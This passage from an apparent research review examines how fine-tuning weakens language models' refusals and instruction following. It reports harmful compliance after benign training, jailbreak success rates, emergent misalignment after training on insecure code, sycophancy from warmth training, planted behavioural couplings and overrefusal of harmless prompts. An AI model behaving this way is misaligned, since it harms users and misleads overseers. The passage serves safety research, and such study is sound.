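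Cao and colleagues also don't explain why arithmetic and exam questions mostly did no damage. One plausible reason is that these questions look alike and don't resemble harmful requests, so a model can learn to answer them without changing how it responds to anything else. Alpaca and Dolly, by contrast, pair many kinds of requests with helpful answers. The range of requests can't be the whole explanation, though, because harmful compliance rose far less when Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from both collections but replaced the answers with the model's own. This agrees with the InstructReplay controls, in which a model's own earlier answers protected its general behaviour better than answers from other sources did.

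The definition of compliance may also make the results for the exam data look better than they are. A model that replied to harmful requests with nonsense would not be complying, so this measure would count its refusals as intact.

Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. Cao and colleagues used both methods to train the same two models on the three instruction datasets. Harmful compliance ended between 41% and 84% with full fine-tuning, compared with 23% to 59% with LoRA.

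Repeating a run with a different random seed could change harmful compliance considerably. Among the LoRA runs, the three seeds for a given model and dataset differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26, for Qwen3-14B trained on Code-Alpaca (10%, 13% and 36%). The gap was even wider for full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly (54%, 69% and 84%). As with the Greek models' missing final lines, a single run gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

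### Do models forget what is harmful?

A rise in harmful compliance could mean that the model's internal states no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones, as the forgetting hypothesis predicts. They could also separate them as well as before while the model refuses less. Cao and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. They trained probes on each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. To measure how well a probe still worked, they used

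$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma},$$

where the two $\mu$ are the average probe scores for each kind of request and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of scores within a kind. They divided the fine-tuned model's $d'$ by the original's, so 100% means that the separation is unchanged.

At the last token of the request, the separation stayed between 97% and 113% in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, immediately before the answer begins, it fell to a median of 38% in models with weakened refusals and 87% in the rest. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which had stayed where they were. Models with larger increases in harmful compliance kept less of the separation, with a rank correlation of −0.87.

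Some loss at the second place is normal, because the model computes the first word of its answer there and fine-tuning always changes answers. As a control, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish long requests from short ones. At the same place, the separation between long and short requests was 58% of its original size in models with weakened refusals and 72% in the others, a much smaller gap than for harmfulness.

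These results are strong evidence against forgetting as the main cause, with two reservations. First, the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request, so a little may be lost there too. Second, a probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change just before the answer causes the weaker refusals.

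*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also attributes the failure to the output side of the model. Training on a small sample of Alpaca raised Llama 3's harmful compliance to 75%, while two other skills, tested with science questions and news articles, declined much less. Two versions of the model that the researchers had prepared complied with none of the harmful requests before the same training and with 60% and 86% of them afterwards, so a perfect refusal score before fine-tuning does little to predict the score afterwards.

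### Does the training objective matter?

All the runs described so far used supervised fine-tuning. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared it with five alternatives on four subjects. The first was a KL penalty for diverging from the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a similar comparison to ordinary supervised training. Inoculation prompting inserts explicit requests for bad behaviour into some training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request and does not adopt it generally. The fifth alternative used special tokens to mark safe and unsafe behaviour.

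The test used jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a refusal, so the results may not carry over to plain requests. The choice of training method made little difference with up to 50,000 tokens of training data, but began to matter at around 200,000. After 800,000 tokens of arithmetic, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B trained with ORPO and 9.3% against the version trained with inoculation prompting. The ORPO version answered 60.0% of arithmetic questions correctly, compared with 73.5% for the inoculation prompting version.

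Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that supervised training and DPO increase vulnerability to jailbreaks the most, and that ORPO and the KL penalty limit it. Their averages over all amounts of training data support this only for ORPO, and only on arithmetic. Jailbreaks on that subject succeeded 6.8% of the time with ORPO, 8.5% with supervised training and 11.5% with the KL penalty, the highest rate of the six methods. On the other three subjects, all the averages were between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points. Averaging over small and large amounts of data may hide differences that appear only with large amounts, but these figures are not a strong reason to prefer one method.

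The comparison was also slightly uneven, because ORPO received pairs of safe and unsafe answers while supervised training received no information about safety. But DPO also received such pairs and did no better than supervised training, so the extra data cannot be the only reason for ORPO's result.

### When training adds refusals

An obvious way to protect refusals is to include examples of them in the training data. When Qi and colleagues did this with Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies with the worst grade fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 refusal examples worked no better than adding 250.

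Methods for preserving refusals during fine-tuning can also push the refusal rate above its original level. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after training on three tasks in turn, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell from 72% to 15% with plain training but rose to 99% with replay, which mixes earlier examples into later training. A 99% refusal rate is excellent only if the requests are harmful. As the title of *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) suggests, a test made up only of harmful requests would give full marks to a model that refused everything.

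Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts during training. They took three models without safety training and trained each on 20,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. Two of the models then handled more than 90% of harmful test prompts safely. All three also refused some harmless prompts that sounded harmful, such as a question about killing a Python process, which means stopping a program. The rate of these refusals depended heavily on the test, with Qwen2.5-7B refusing 13% of such prompts in one collection and 66% in another.

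The researchers also tracked refusal probability, the total probability a model gives to a list of stock refusals. Partway through training, it reached about 10% for a request to describe how a hurricane forms. This measures a tendency to refuse, and the model may still answer the question. The list also includes "No,", which can begin a good answer. But refusal probability also rose sharply across 300 ordinary prompts, so the rise was not limited to the hurricane request.

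To explain why refusals spread, Lu and colleagues used a standard approximation for a small training step. Training on answer $y$ to prompt $x$ changes the model's predictions for another prompt $x'$ by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mathcal{G}$ is the error on the training example, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. $\mathcal{K}$ compares the gradients of the two prompts. When it is large, training on one prompt strongly affects the model's response to the other. The researchers found that $\mathcal{K}$ was large between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, and stayed large throughout training. They measured only its size, on 25 prompts of each kind and for the first token of the answer. The size shows how strongly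 two prompts are linked, but not whether training on one makes the model more or less likely to refuse the other.

Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before the safety training. It pushes apart the activations for the two kinds of prompt in the middle of the network and keeps the later layers frozen. The table compares it with ordinary safety training and with safety training that also includes harmless prompts that sound harmful, paired with suitable answers. OR-Bench and PHTest are collections of such prompts. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons in which an LLM judge preferred the model's answer to the answer from the model with ordinary safety training.

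| Model | Training | OR-Bench prompts answered (%) | PHTest prompts answered (%) | Harmful prompts handled safely (%) | Answers preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 72 | 75 | 72 | 50.0 |
| | Extra harmless prompts | 69 | 75 | 77 | 50.1 |
| | Contrastive refinement | 83 | 86 | 81 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 34 | 80 | 95 | 50.0 |
| | Extra harmless prompts | 53 | 83 | 95 | 49.9 |
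| | Contrastive refinement | 71 | 91 | 94 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 59 | 85 | 93 | 50.0 |
| | Extra harmless prompts | 59 | 85 | 91 | 49.7 |
| | Contrastive refinement | 85 | 90 | 91 | 46.0 |

Contrastive refinement reduced overrefusal in every model with little loss of safety. However, the judge rated the two larger models' answers lower, and Llama-3-8B's score on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%. A developer who used this method to fix overrefusal would need to check for new drift elsewhere.

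### The same data in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning on the same material could weaken or strengthen refusals. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 harmless examples in English and translate them into eight other languages, then fine-tuned six small models on each version. They tested each model on 440 harmful requests in English and on translations of those requests into its training language. Including repeats and variations, they evaluated 357 models. The table gives harmful compliance before and after training for the three smallest models in three of the languages.

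| Model | Training language | English requests (%) | Requests in the training language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | |
| | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | |
| | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | |
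| | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

After Hindi training, Llama-3.2-1B complied with more harmful requests in English and fewer in Hindi. The larger Gemma-3-4B usually did the reverse after non-English training, becoming more cautious in English and much less cautious in the training language. The extreme case was Portuguese, where it complied with four times as many harmful requests as before. Models usually start from lower compliance outside English, so a fourfold rise can be smaller in percentage points than it sounds. Still, a developer who tested that model only in English would have missed the increase.

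A general ability test would not have revealed it either. Hawkins and colleagues gave every model a short version of MMLU and found no consistent relation between changes in that score and changes in harmful compliance. Both rose in Gemma-3-1B, but in Llama-3.2-1B compliance rose as the score fell.

Translation errors could explain some of the differences between languages. The researchers translated replies back into English before scoring them, and native speakers found these translations accurate at least 91% of the time in six languages but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog. The Irish training data also had serious errors in 17% of the examples checked. Portuguese had neither problem, so bad translation probably doesn't explain the fourfold rise there. In a smaller check on models with 8 to 14 billion weights, Llama again became more compliant with harmful English requests and the Qwen models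 less compliant.

### When nonsense counts as safe or unsafe

Hawkins and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests after training because its answers had deteriorated, not because it had become more cautious. It also complied with fewer harmless requests. When they trained models for longer, harmful compliance often dropped to zero, probably for the same reason. A refusal test that counts only compliance would therefore rate a broken model as very safe.

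The opposite mistake is to count incoherent replies as unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council (2026) trained Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions whose answers were single letters. The model then often replied to harmful requests with a single letter as well. Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe text, flagged many of these replies as unsafe. In the version with the best science score, the share of replies flagged rose from 27% before training to 49%. For Qwen-3-8B, the same training raised the share from 7% to 36%. A single letter gives no help with a harmful request, so these figures largely reflect lost coherence.

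Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside any safety score. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and they used the much older GPT-2. Incoherent replies tend to have high perplexity, which makes it a useful warning sign, but reading a sample of the replies would reveal just as quickly that a model answers everything with one letter.

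Graders can disagree even about coherent replies, because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. Fraser and colleagues describe a request for insults to use on a relative at dinner. One model replied with a vague remark about the economy, which the grading model counted as fulfilling the request although it contained no insult. In the later study, graders that measured compliance generally reported higher rates than Llama Guard, which measured harm. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

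The choice of test prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies much less often than the original model on one public set of harmful requests, but more often on another. Findings also differ on how longer training affects safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually got worse at first and then recovered, while Fraser and colleagues found that harmful compliance kept rising or stayed high. The two groups used different models, datasets and graders, so training length may not explain the difference.

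Refusal rates also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed. At the same point in training, one version complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. Part of that gap came from random sampling of the answers, but turning sampling off does not make a test exactly repeatable. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports that rerunning the same model without sampling changed between 1.0% and 4.3% of refusal verdicts, because of tiny rounding differences that depend on which prompts the computer processes together. These changes nearly cancelled out, moving the overall result by at most one percentage point, but a developer comparing individual prompts would still see some refusals appear and disappear even though the model was the same.

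## Why does training on one task alter unrelated answers?

SmolLM3's biomedical training data contained no letters, yet the model stopped writing proper ones. One possible reason is that all prompts use the same weights, so an update made for one prompt alters the answers to others. Another is that the model takes on a character suggested by the training answers, along with that character's other habits. Or it may keep its old abilities but misjudge what kind of task it has been given. These explanations are compatible, because all fine-tuning acts through the weights. They differ on what the shared weights represent and whether the old behaviour can still be recovered.

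### Shared weights

Suppose a trainer makes one update on answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $L$ for the training loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the new weights are $\theta-\eta\nabla L(x,y)$. Now take any measurement $f$ on a different prompt $x'$, such as the log-probability of a one-sentence reply. For a small update, it changes by approximately

$$\Delta f(x')\approx-\eta\,\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla L(x,y).$$

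The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is zero if no weight affects the answers to both prompts, or if the effects cancel. Otherwise the update also changes the answer to $x'$, even though $x'$ never appeared in training. The approximation Lu and colleagues used to explain why refusals spread is the same formula with more of the network's structure written out.

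A toy model shows how large the effect can be. Let the chance of a short answer on task $i$ be $\sigma(w+v_i)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. All tasks share the weight $w$, and only task $i$ uses $v_i$. At the start, $w=0$ and every $v_i=-2$, so each task gets short answers 12% of the time. Training on task 1 then raises its rate of short answers to 95%, which means $w+v_1$ rises from $-2$ to 2.94. Because both weights have the same gradient, each rises by 2.47. On task 2, $w+v_2$ is now $2.47-2=0.47$, which gives short answers 62% of the time.

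A smaller learning rate would not help in this model, since training would reach the same result in more steps. Stopping when task 1 reached 50% would limit task 2 to 27%, but would leave task 1 only partly learned. Training only $v_1$ would leave task 2 unchanged, but in a real model nobody knows which of several billion weights affect only the trained task.

Awasthi and colleagues prove a more general result for models trained on a few examples with a squared-error loss. If the weights move only a little, gradient descent stays close to the set of directions spanned by the training examples' gradients, called the tangent space $T$. The researchers define its overlap with a collection $R$ of other prompts, for a model with one output $f$, as

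$$\gamma^2=\min_{u\in T,\ \|u\|=1}\ \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim R}\big[(\nabla f(x')\cdot u)^2\big].$$

This is the least that the outputs on $R$ can change, in average squared terms, when the weights move one unit within $T$. In the toy model, $T$ contains a single direction, in which $w$ and $v_1$ rise together, and its overlap with task 2 is ½. The weights must move some minimum distance to fit the new examples, so the spillover is at least a constant times $\gamma^2\|r_0\|^2/\sigma_{\max}^2$. Here $r_0$ is the list of initial errors on the training examples, and $\sigma_{\max}$ measures how strongly the outputs on those examples respond to the weights.

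Keeping the weights close to their starting values doesn't remove the problem, because it doesn't change the overlap. The researchers checked this on small networks, including one with a single attention layer. They trained each network on two populations of artificial inputs, changed the labels of a few inputs from one population, and measured the outputs on the other. Penalizing weight changes made them substantially smaller, but large overlap still produced large spillover. Spillover even grew when the second population was further from the training examples, though this is less surprising for their linear models, where larger inputs automatically magnify the effect of any weight change.

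The theorem's guarantee weakens as the training set grows, because it depends on the direction with the least overlap. The researchers also tested no language models. The theorem shows that outputs must change, but it does not predict whether a model will write shorter letters or adopt a nineteenth-century vocabulary. Explanations in terms of characters are more useful for predicting changes of this kind.

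### A change of character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic have proposed that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that strengthening one behaviour selects a character who has it. The main evidence comes from training on insecure code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

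Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code altered a model's unrelated answers, but training on secure code did not. Training on the same insecure code also had no such effect when the user in the examples had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The answers were identical in the two insecure datasets, so the code alone cannot explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent made the difference, because it deceives a user in one dataset and helps a teacher in the other.

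Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this difference in the gradients of an open Qwen programming model. Gradients from the two datasets were often at right angles or opposed, even though both datasets had the same target answers. This fits the idea that training on the two datasets pushes the model in different directions. But "opposed" may be too strong, because Giordani subtracted a mean from the gradients before comparing them. If that mean covered both datasets, any consistent difference between them would look like opposition. The measurement also covered only one of the model's weight matrices.

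Betley and colleagues also cite a study that found a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, and it then became active on questions unrelated to programming.

The effect is less general than the first results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original researchers picked their eight questions because those questions had shown interesting behaviour, and that a set of 48 questions fixed in advance produced misaligned answers only 6% of the time. They trained one version of each of 12 open models on secure code and another on insecure code, repeated the training once, and compared how the two versions completed 240 sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became more misaligned after insecure code in both runs, while three others did so in one run.

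Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appeared late in training. On average, the models had learned 93% of the programming task by the last checkpoint without a statistically significant effect. They conclude that stopping early usually prevents the problem. However, a non-significant result can still hide a small effect, and Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about early stopping because of their measurements on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. The effect also depends on which checkpoint is fine-tuned. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same insecure-code training made some pretraining checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer.

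Giordani suggests instead that fine-tuning wears away safety training and the behaviour of the pretrained model returns. In one example, the pretrained model and the model trained on insecure code gave a harmful sentence similar probabilities, while the safety-trained model made it much less likely. But Betley and colleagues found that a purely pretrained Qwen model gave many more misaligned answers after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Loss of safety training alone would not explain this difference, because the model had no safety training to lose. However, the model answered everything with code, so they had to embed their questions in a web-programming task, and some of the answers counted as misaligned may just have been more bad code.

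Training on outdated bird names produced a nineteenth-century persona, which is also hard to explain as erosion of safety training, because that loss would not favour any particular century. The persona is easier to explain if the model learned to play a character from the period when people used those names.

Training a model to have a desirable trait can also give it unwanted ones. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the replies to sound warmer while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on these conversations and tested them on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user stated a false belief, such as thinking that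 London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. This tendency to agree with users' mistakes is known as sycophancy. The gap also widened when users said they were sad.

As a control, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies. Depending on the test, errors rose by up to 3 points or fell by up to 13, so fine-tuning alone did not explain the warm models' higher error rates. Scores on MMLU and school arithmetic barely changed in most of the warm models. Without any training, telling the original models to be warm in a system prompt also raised error rates, though less consistently. Because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, these models must already have associated warmth with agreement.

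New data can weaken a learned association, such as one between warmth and compliance with harmful requests. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that ordinary warmth training made jailbreaks succeed more often in two of four models. They then rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and distrustful, and the replies to be warm but calming. After training on these conversations, all four models sounded warmer and resisted jailbreaks better than the originals. Some of the calming replies set limits or refused, so the data may have taught caution directly instead of weakening the association.

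In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest causal test by creating an association themselves. They wrote 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated behaviours and mixed them with ordinary web text. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After training on this mix, the model showed almost none of either behaviour. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers in the rubber-duck style. Although none of these mentioned friendship, the model began urging users to let their friendships drift away.

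The researchers call such a link a behavioural coupling. Across three characters and two models, the untrained behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of replies. It never appeared when the researchers skipped the documents or the later fine-tuning. Training on a similar behaviour instead, such as another explanatory style, brought it out in at most 10% of replies.

Couplings also formed chains. The researchers added documents about a second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training the model in the rubber-duck style then led it to recommend whisky in 64% of replies to questions on the subject, although no document mentioned both the duck style and whisky. Someone searching the training data for the source of the whisky advice would have to connect two sets of documents.

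The experiment shows that training on documents about a character can cause side effects in later training, but not how often ordinary text does this. The instructions for writing the documents spelled out the associations more explicitly than most real texts do. For example, they included the rule that anything that prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia.

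### A wrong guess about the task

A letter reduced to one sentence doesn't obviously reveal a new character. The model may instead be treating the request as another biomedical quiz question. According to the summary in *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that fine-tuning shifts a model's implicit guess about its task towards the training data. This suppresses other abilities, but different prompts can still bring them out. One can express the idea as

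$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_t p(t\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,t),$$

where $t$ runs over the kinds of task that prompt $x$ might represent. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability that a request for a letter counts as a quiz question from 1% to 60%. Most replies will then be a single sentence, even if the model writes letters as well as ever once it treats the request as one.

On this account, drift should be greatest on prompts that look like the training prompts, and there is some evidence of this. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences produced by a model with instructions to be evil. It gave misaligned answers most often when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained a small Gemma model on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. With the smallest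 LoRA matrices, its misalignment score was 39 out of 100 on unrelated questions about pictures and 1 on text-only questions. Both results also fit the shared-weights explanation, because similar prompts probably have similar gradients.

If this account is right, the old behaviour should also return easily. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ten examples that taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to be absolutely obedient cut its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. Ten examples are unlikely to have rebuilt everything the original safety training had taught. But the test contained only harmful requests, so the model may have learned to refuse everything.

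The same study's recovery of old facts is stronger evidence, because brief retraining brought accuracy back to 96% without including the tested facts. The researchers traced much of the disruption to the network's lowest layers. When they froze these layers, accuracy on old tasks after a series of fine-tunings rose from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried that didn't use stored data reached at most 22%.

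Some abilities that seem lost after fine-tuning can be recovered without changing the model's weights. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) found a string of numerical vectors that, when placed before the text, let a chat model predict ordinary text almost as well as its pretrained original. *Knowing but Not Saying* examined factual questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. Most of these failures were mismatches of format or length, and comparatively few were clear cases of the model giving the wrong name.

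Fine-tuning may most easily displace the habits a model learned last. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on new material lowered IFEval scores by about 8 to 15 points and barely affected MMLU. Skills that had improved more between pretraining and the finished assistant fell more afterwards, with a correlation of about 0.9. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning returns a model towards its pretrained behaviour. That may explain why the model ignores instructions, but not the eight-word letter, whose brevity came from the new data. A pretrained model tends to keep writing, as the one asked about the US president did.

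In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long a suppressed ability survives. They trained a small model on passages in English and French, then on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French long before the hundredth update. Yet until about the hundredth update, it still represented coherent French sentences differently from shuffled ones, and it recovered its French immediately when the researchers put French back into the training data. Later, this internal distinction faded and relearning became much harder.

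One proposed explanation for the two speeds, tested on an artificial grammar, is based on how far training moves each weight. Adam, a common training algorithm, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, $\eta$, at each update. After $t$ updates in a consistent direction, the weight has moved about $\eta t$, but after $t$ updates in random directions, it has moved only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Moving a given distance therefore takes a number of updates proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second. In the test, suppression of the old output followed the $1/\eta$ rule, and loss of the internal structure followed the $1/\eta^2$ rule. A learning rate ten times smaller would thus delay the suppression tenfold and the loss of structure a hundredfold.

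Pulling the weights back towards their original values slowed or prevented the deeper loss but did not stop the initial suppression. This agrees with Awasthi and colleagues' finding that small weight changes can still alter behaviour. Luo and colleagues' French experiment shows how English-only fine-tuning could make an assistant answer French customers in English, but the model they tested was a small text predictor that had never learned to follow instructions.

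Palit and colleagues connect hidden knowledge to shared gradients. In their simplified model, each fact has an internal key, and all keys share a common part because questions about facts resemble one another. A step of training on new facts moves the internal state of every old fact by about $-\eta\alpha\bar\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the common part and $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient on the new facts. This shift favours the kinds of answer found in the new data, so the old answers become less likely. But since the old facts all move together, the differences between them remain.

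They tested this on OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. After training it on new facts, they removed the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Further training also brought back many old facts when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they were about real products. In the second case, someone looking only at the test scores would have concluded that the old facts were permanently lost. Removing the strongest direction still restored most of them, although the model also lost some of the new facts.

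### Why a model's own outputs disturb it less

If the damage comes partly from incidental features of the training answers, answers the model might have written itself should cause less. The results of the InstructReplay controls were consistent with this. Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it has just produced. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites several studies in which such training preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. In one, researchers compared two supervised datasets with different but equally correct answers. The datasets led to different losses, and both preserved old abilities less well than reinforcement learning.

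A hypothetical example shows why training a model to answer correctly can have such different side effects. Suppose half of a model's answers to a new task are correct, and one in ten of the correct answers is short. Reinforcement learning could remove the wrong answers without changing the proportions among the correct ones. The new model would then always be right and still give long answers 90% of the time. Its KL divergence from the original, with the new model first in the formula, would be $-\ln 0.5=0.69$. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset of only short, correct answers would also produce a model that is always right. But its answers would all be of a kind that made up only 5% of the original's output, so the divergence would be at least $-\ln 0.05=3.0$.

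In general, the closest model that always answers correctly is the original with its wrong answers removed:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{p_0(y\mid x)}{p_0(\text{correct}\mid x)}\quad\text{for correct }y.$$

Shenfeld and colleagues argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning on answers the model generates during training tends to find solutions close to the original model, while supervised training can move further away, depending on its data. This explains why, in their experiments, the divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on the new task predicted forgetting.

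The protection depends on the reward, as Choo and colleagues' experiment on language confusion showed when replies became shorter. A model that stays close to the original on the new task may still change its answers to other prompts, because the gradients of those prompts determine how the answers change.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ most clearly in which answers they expect to change and in what should bring the old ones back.

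| Explanation | Answers most likely to change | What should restore the old answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Those whose gradients overlap with the gradients of the training examples, whatever the subject | Removing the overlapping part of the update |
| Change of character | Those that reveal traits which the model associates with the trained behaviour | Data that show the behaviour in a different kind of character |
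| Wrong guess about the task | Those to prompts that resemble the training prompts or give few clues about the task | A clearer prompt or a few examples |

Before fine-tuning, a developer can test whether traits are associated by prompting the reference model to show the intended behaviour and checking whether others appear. This worked for warmth and for the invented characters, where a prompt for one behaviour brought out the other in 45% to 56% of replies. But a negative result is only weak evidence that fine-tuning will be safe, because the test would have missed the insecure-code problem. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which examples placed in a prompt caused misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time when the examples came from medicine or security, but never when they were insecure code.

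If a few new examples quickly restore a model's original behavior, fine-tuning didn't erase that behavior. But the recovery doesn't show how the examples worked. They could have corrected the model's wrong guess about the task, selected a different character, or pushed the shared weights back.

Hahm and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of a character from overlap between directions in the model's activations. They added a vector to the activations that made the model show one of a character's two behaviours, and the other appeared too. To test whether the behaviours merely shared a direction, they removed the second behaviour's direction from the vector. The second behaviour still appeared in up to 60% to 80% of replies, depending on the character. As far as their method could measure, the link was therefore more than an overlap between the two directions.

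The fine-tuned SmolLM3 would suit all three tests. If it has misidentified the task, a short example of letter writing in the prompt should restore the full lowercase letter. If it has adopted a terse expert's persona, its replies should be curt in ordinary conversation too, but there would be no particular reason to expect it to ignore a rule about capitals. If neither explanation holds, the dot product between the gradients of the letter and the biomedical answers should still predict which instructions it drops. None of these studies ran all three tests on the same fine-tuned model.

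## Which held-out instruction suites exist, and what does each miss?

Much of the evidence that fine-tuned models stop following instructions comes from one public test, IFEval. Developers can choose from many other suites, but their designers mostly wanted to rank models against each other. A suite can do that well and still be bad at comparing a model with its own earlier version.

### Three meanings of "held out"

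Researchers call a test "held out" in three senses. In the weakest, the test prompts did not appear in training, but similar ones did. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) split IFEval this way, building training data from 433 of its prompts and testing on the other 108. A model can pass such a test by learning the few kinds of constraint that both parts share.

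A stricter test uses kinds of constraints that were absent from training. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their IFEval data, its accuracy rose from 71.2% to 90.7% on the 108 remaining prompts, but only from 26.5% to 32.0% on IFBench, which shares no constraints with IFEval.

In the third sense, a suite is held out from the developers' choices. Even if a suite never enters the training data, a team that runs it on ten checkpoints and releases the one with the best score has fitted its choice to the suite. Researchers in the Tülu 3 project, which turned Llama 3.1 base models into assistants, tried to prevent this. They consulted eleven tests and a group of refusal tests throughout development and kept seven other tests for the final models (*Tulu 3*, 2024). They designed the reserved tests separately but matched them to the same skills. For example, they matched IFEval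 with IFEval-OOD, a new test with 52 constraints that are not in IFEval.

The final model with 8 billion weights scored 82.4% on IFEval, which was used during development, and 24.3% on IFEval-OOD, which was reserved for testing. The gap alone proves little, because IFEval-OOD's constraints may be harder. Retraining with parts of the data removed gives better evidence. Removing a set of synthetic examples called persona data lowered the model's IFEval score after supervised fine-tuning from 72.8% to 53.6%, but its IFEval-OOD score barely changed, going from 17.6% to 18.0%.

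The reserved tests also showed that training had changed the models' default formatting. One of the development tests, MATH, often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. The trained models also used LaTeX in the reserved mathematics test, where nobody had asked for it. This often disrupted their reasoning and prevented the grading program from finding their answers. On MATH alone, the habit would have looked like good formatting. The reserved tests did not include a refusal test, so the project could not check its safety choices in the same way.

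### How IFEval checks an answer

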